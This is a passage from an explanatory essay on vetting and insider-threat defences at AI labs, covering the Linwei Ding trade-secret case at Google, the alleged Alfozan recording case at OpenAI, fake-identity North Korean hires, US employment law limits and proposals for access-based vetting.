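A false alarm mostly harms the person flagged. The Society Pages describes experiments in which a criminal record cut white job applicants' chances of a callback by 50% and Black applicants' by 64%. A lab that treated all criminal records alike could therefore add to an existing inequality. False alarms may also harm society, because steady work seems to help people avoid crime. Lundquist and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a New York jobs programme reduced new convictions by about 22% among people who joined it soon after leaving prison.

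At an AI lab, the people whom background checks wrongly exclude may more often be foreign researchers, because their records are harder to find. The nuclear rule partly addresses this problem. If an applicant has lived abroad and lacks seven years of American credit history, the operator must try to get financial information from the other country and document its attempts. The operator doesn't have to count the missing history against the applicant.

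A lab also has options besides hiring someone or turning them away. It could let a flagged engineer work on a product that doesn't require access to model weights while it looks into the concern. If the flag turned out to be a mistake, the engineer would have lost some access for a few weeks but kept the job.

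## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole secrets about the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recording device in a conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. Court documents give dates for most of the warning signs in both cases, so readers can work out which ones a check before hiring could have found.

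### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before joining Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. At Google he wrote software that helped its data-centre chips do AI work efficiently.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced to 12 months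 less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

The dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). This is the prosecutors' account, and the jury didn't have to accept every detail to convict him.

| Date | Warning sign | Before hiring? | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 | Uploads more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | No | Network monitoring |
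| June 13, 2022 onwards | Receives emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, at about $14,800 a month | No | Disclosure by Ding |
| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | Stays in China, where he helps the startup raise money | No | Questions about travel and outside work |
| By May 30, 2023 | Founds and runs his own AI company in China | No | A search for outside business interests |
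| November 24, 2023 | Pitches the company to investors in Beijing | No | The same search |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploads more files while in China | No | Network monitoring, which caught it |
| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | Has a colleague scan his badge so that he seems to be at the office | No | The colleague, or security cameras |
| December 14, 2023 | Books a one-way ticket to Beijing | No | Little that an employer can normally see |

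Everything in the table happened at least three years after Google hired him. A background check in 2019 would have found a series of ordinary technology jobs, and nothing in the court documents suggests he was already planning a theft.

Google monitored some transfers out of its network. Ding got around the monitoring by copying text from confidential files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Google's investigators found the uploads when they searched his network activity history on or about December 29, 2023, 19 months after the first upload.

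Google had an earlier chance to catch Ding. After it noticed the upload from China, an investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for three more weeks, until Google learned about the pitch in Beijing. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the statement. If Google had searched his older uploads as soon as it found the new one, it would probably have exposed him then.

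Google also restricted its sensitive files to employees whose jobs related to them, but Ding was one of those employees. Because the stolen files included chip designs as well as software, a stricter limit might have kept some of them from him, but it couldn't have kept him from the material he needed for his work.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he dismissed the espionage charges. At sentencing, however, he described it as systematic and brazen. If an amateur could take secrets unnoticed for nearly a year, a trained spy might do much better.

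### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan has degrees from MIT and Berkeley and interned at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026 (The National gives October 8), and OpenAI fired him the same day.

He faces a single charge of using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports that in October his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyers have since portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer and argued that the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. A judge released him on a $1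 million bond in November, and his trial should begin in January.

No court has tested the allegations below. The dates come from news reports of the prosecutors' filings, including Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* and Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*.

| Date | Alleged warning sign | Before hiring? | What might have revealed it |
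|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Often messages a member of the Saudi royal family, who urges him to join a Saudi AI venture | Unclear, because he joined in the middle of 2025 | Disclosure by Alfozan |
| August and September 2026 | Is in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, including the minister | No | Questions about foreign contacts |
| Around September 9 | Searches for internal information about the ministry's visit to OpenAI | No | Monitoring of internal tools |
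| September | Records dozens of meetings in three weeks and photographs a confidential document | No | Searches of meeting rooms |
| Days before September 28 | Uses his wife's chatbot account to research recording devices | No | Little that an employer can normally see |
| September 28 | Hides a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a conference room television | No | A search of the room, which found it on September 30 |
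| October 5 | Returns to inspect the device, and leaves a second recorder in an unattended bag | No | Cameras and security staff, who found the second recorder |
| Before October 9 | Books one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for October 12 | No | Little that an employer can normally see |

Some of these signs could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a familiar figure among people who work with both Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia. He had hosted a discussion that the Saudi minister attended, so at least some of his contact with the government was fairly open. Prosecutors also made much of the flight that a member of the Saudi military booked for his wife and son shortly after his arrest. His lawyer told the court that the man was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem. (OpenAI had dismissed Alfozan by then.)

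Prosecutors say he had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, but the device behind the television had been there for only about two days when staff found it. If both claims are right, he must have made most of the recordings earlier or with other devices. That would mean OpenAI found the last recorder quickly but had missed several weeks of recording.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out who had planted the device, and has no sign that anyone took model weights, source code or customer data. Security cameras had also recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he wasn't authorised to attend meetings there, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA, arrestohet një shtetas saudit nën dyshimin se vendosi pajisje regjistrimi*.

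### What each safeguard could have caught

| Safeguard | Ding | Alfozan, if the allegations are true |
|---|---|---|
| Check before hiring | Nothing known | Perhaps the contact with the royal family, if it had begun and he admitted it |
| Continuous vetting | His outside job, his company and his long stay in China | His contacts with Saudi officials |
| Access limits | Some of the chip designs | Internal documents about meetings with the Saudi government |
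| Monitoring | The uploads of 2022 and 2023 | The searches, the recorder and his visits to the room |

Continuous vetting would have helped only if it went beyond official records. Neither man has a known criminal history, and debt seems an unlikely warning sign for Alfozan, since OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in equity when he joined. The company would have had to ask about outside work and foreign contacts and check the answers. Google's employment agreement already banned conflicting business activities, but Ding didn't disclose his. Searching the internet for his name and "CEO" might have revealed more than having him sign another form, although much of the material would have been in Chinese.

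A colleague could also have reported Ding. The employee who scanned his badge, an intern according to prosecutors, knew he was pretending to be at the office. Nuclear plants require staff to report such behaviour. An intern may find it hard to refuse a senior engineer, so a lab with the same rule would need to explain it on the first day and let staff report to someone other than their manager.

An older case at Twitter was similar. A Saudi official approached Ahmad Abouammo only after Twitter had hired him. Abouammo joined in November 2013 and met the official when he visited the company's offices the following May, according to Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*. Prosecutors said the official gave Abouammo a watch worth at least $20,000, which Abouammo didn't report, and that Abouammo then looked up private details of the kingdom's critics. A court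 convicted him in 2022 and sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

Like the figures on American spies, these cases leave out anyone who failed a background check before being hired, so they probably make such checks look less useful than they are.

### Applicants with false identities

Verification before hiring helps most when applicants lie about who they are. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

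North Korea has directed thousands of IT workers to seek remote jobs abroad, mainly to earn money for the government. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired one of them as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check found nothing wrong because he was using an American's stolen identity. The company discovered the problem only when his new work laptop began loading malware.

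So an employer has to confirm both that the identity has a good record and that it belongs to the person on the screen. It can compare the applicant's face with an official document, ask them to collect the laptop in person, and call former employers on numbers it found itself. An address isn't enough, because someone else can keep the laptop there. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison, kept laptops in her home so that North Koreans working for more than 300 companies would seem to be in the United States.

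These measures cost little, and a genuine applicant can usually satisfy them in a few minutes. They would not have stopped Ding or Alfozan, who worked under their real names.

### What American law lets an employer ask

A private employer can check much of a candidate's background, but it usually needs the candidate's cooperation. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell the candidate in writing and get written permission before it buys a report from a screening firm. It must also give the candidate a copy before rejecting them because of the report.

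California, where most leading AI labs have their headquarters, has further rules for reports on a person's character and way of life. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer using an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and that the candidate may ask for the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counter-intelligence assessment. This is a problem in the few cases where the assessment contains secrets, but in ordinary cases the right to see a report lets people discover that a firm has confused them with someone else.

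Federal law generally lets private employers ask about convictions, but rejecting everyone who has one can be illegal discrimination if it excludes some racial groups far more than others without a good business reason. In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before asking. Before withdrawing the offer over a conviction, they must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. They generally can't ask about arrests that didn't lead to a conviction.

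Employers must confirm that every new employee has the right to work in the United States, but they generally can't reject a citizen, a refugee or a recent permanent resident because of citizenship status, or reject anyone because of national origin. There are exceptions, for example when another law or a government contract requires citizenship. A lab can ask all candidates for a sensitive job about their ties to foreign governments, but asking only those born in China would risk a lawsuit.

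Some checks are open only to the government. A lab can't look up border records or search intelligence files to see whether a candidate has met a known spy. Nuclear operators get fingerprint searches from the FBI, but a lab usually can't unless a law authorises one.

### What AI labs do now

AI labs have recently hired many former counter-intelligence staff. *Help wanted*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a hiring tracker that describes this recruitment as new at these companies, with most salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles.

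Labs also restrict movement within their buildings. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

Some AI labs train staff to be wary of strangers who approach them outside the office. OpenAI has told employees about a spy who repeatedly came to a playground with a child and asked an employee about their work. It also warns about strangers who offer money or romance, and tells staff to wipe whiteboards and avoid wearing the company's logo in public. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. This training might have helped with someone like Abouammo, whom a foreign official cultivated over several months, but it seems unlikely to stop an employee who has already decided to steal.

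Much less is public about vetting. Anthropic vets applicants after deciding to offer them a job, according to its privacy notice for applicants, and it told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insiders. The labs have published little about which records they search, how far back they go, whether they repeat the checks or what would disqualify someone. They could at least publish a list of their checks, as the nuclear industry does.

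### Complaints about OpenAI's security

Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI announced that it had found the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried, that staff had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

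They complained mainly that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool in much this way to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such a tool should return only documents that the employee using it has a reason to see. Since his arrest, researchers have also called for tighter limits on employees' access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

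The former employees also complained that OpenAI didn't regularly review the security of its internal tools, including the test environments for new models. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository.

OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The company says the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights, and that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, and another said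 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

The complaints and the reply may both be accurate, since many of the complaints concern earlier years. Outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed. An auditor with access to the permission records could count how many employees can open each repository and how many have used it lately.

### Vetting according to access

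The American government has considered restricting access by nationality, a much blunter approach. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. Officials had also floated barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models.

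Joe Khawam and his co-author Schnabel responded in July, in the Just Security article. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, according to Just Security. The article proposes that labs copy the technology control plans that defence contractors and chip makers use. These plans are written rules about who may see controlled technology. They matter because showing such technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country.

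Under their plan, the depth of vetting would depend on how much damage an employee's access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about regular travel, continuing contacts and business ties in certain countries.
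- The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, scrutiny of their finances and foreign ties, and continuous vetting.

Labs would also log employees' questions to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains. Some employees would still need an export licence, and labs might have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons tests. A presidential memorandum from June already offers AI companies help with vetting. For the most sensitive checks, the government could give the lab only a recommendation, without sharing the intelligence behind it. This would avoid showing secrets to candidates, but someone whom the government wrongly advised against would have no way to correct the mistake. Khawam and Schnabel don't propose an appeal process, but there should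 probably be one.

Grading background checks by access makes sense because it reserves the most intrusive questions for the jobs where a mistake would do the most harm. But it might not have caught Alfozan, who worked on products. Prosecutors accuse him of recording conversations, which requires no access to model weights. To cover cases like his, a lab would also have to treat access to rooms and meeting records as sensitive.

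### Calls to exclude foreign nationals

Some people want to focus on nationality. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. She points out that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. Several Trump administration officials also consider employing Chinese nationals a vulnerability.

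Governments do pressure their citizens abroad, and someone with family in an authoritarian country may find it hard to refuse a request. But a ban would remove a large part of the workforce. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* makes a related point about government research funding, arguing that if people are excluded because of their affiliations, a hostile country is more likely to gain their skills.

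The China Initiative is a recent example of how suspicion can go wrong. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Even people prosecutors never charged may have decided it was safer to work elsewhere.

A ban would also have missed the people in these cases. American export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload, and Alfozan became one in 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Abouammo was an American citizen. Labs would do better to ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about outside work, money and foreign contacts, wherever they were born.
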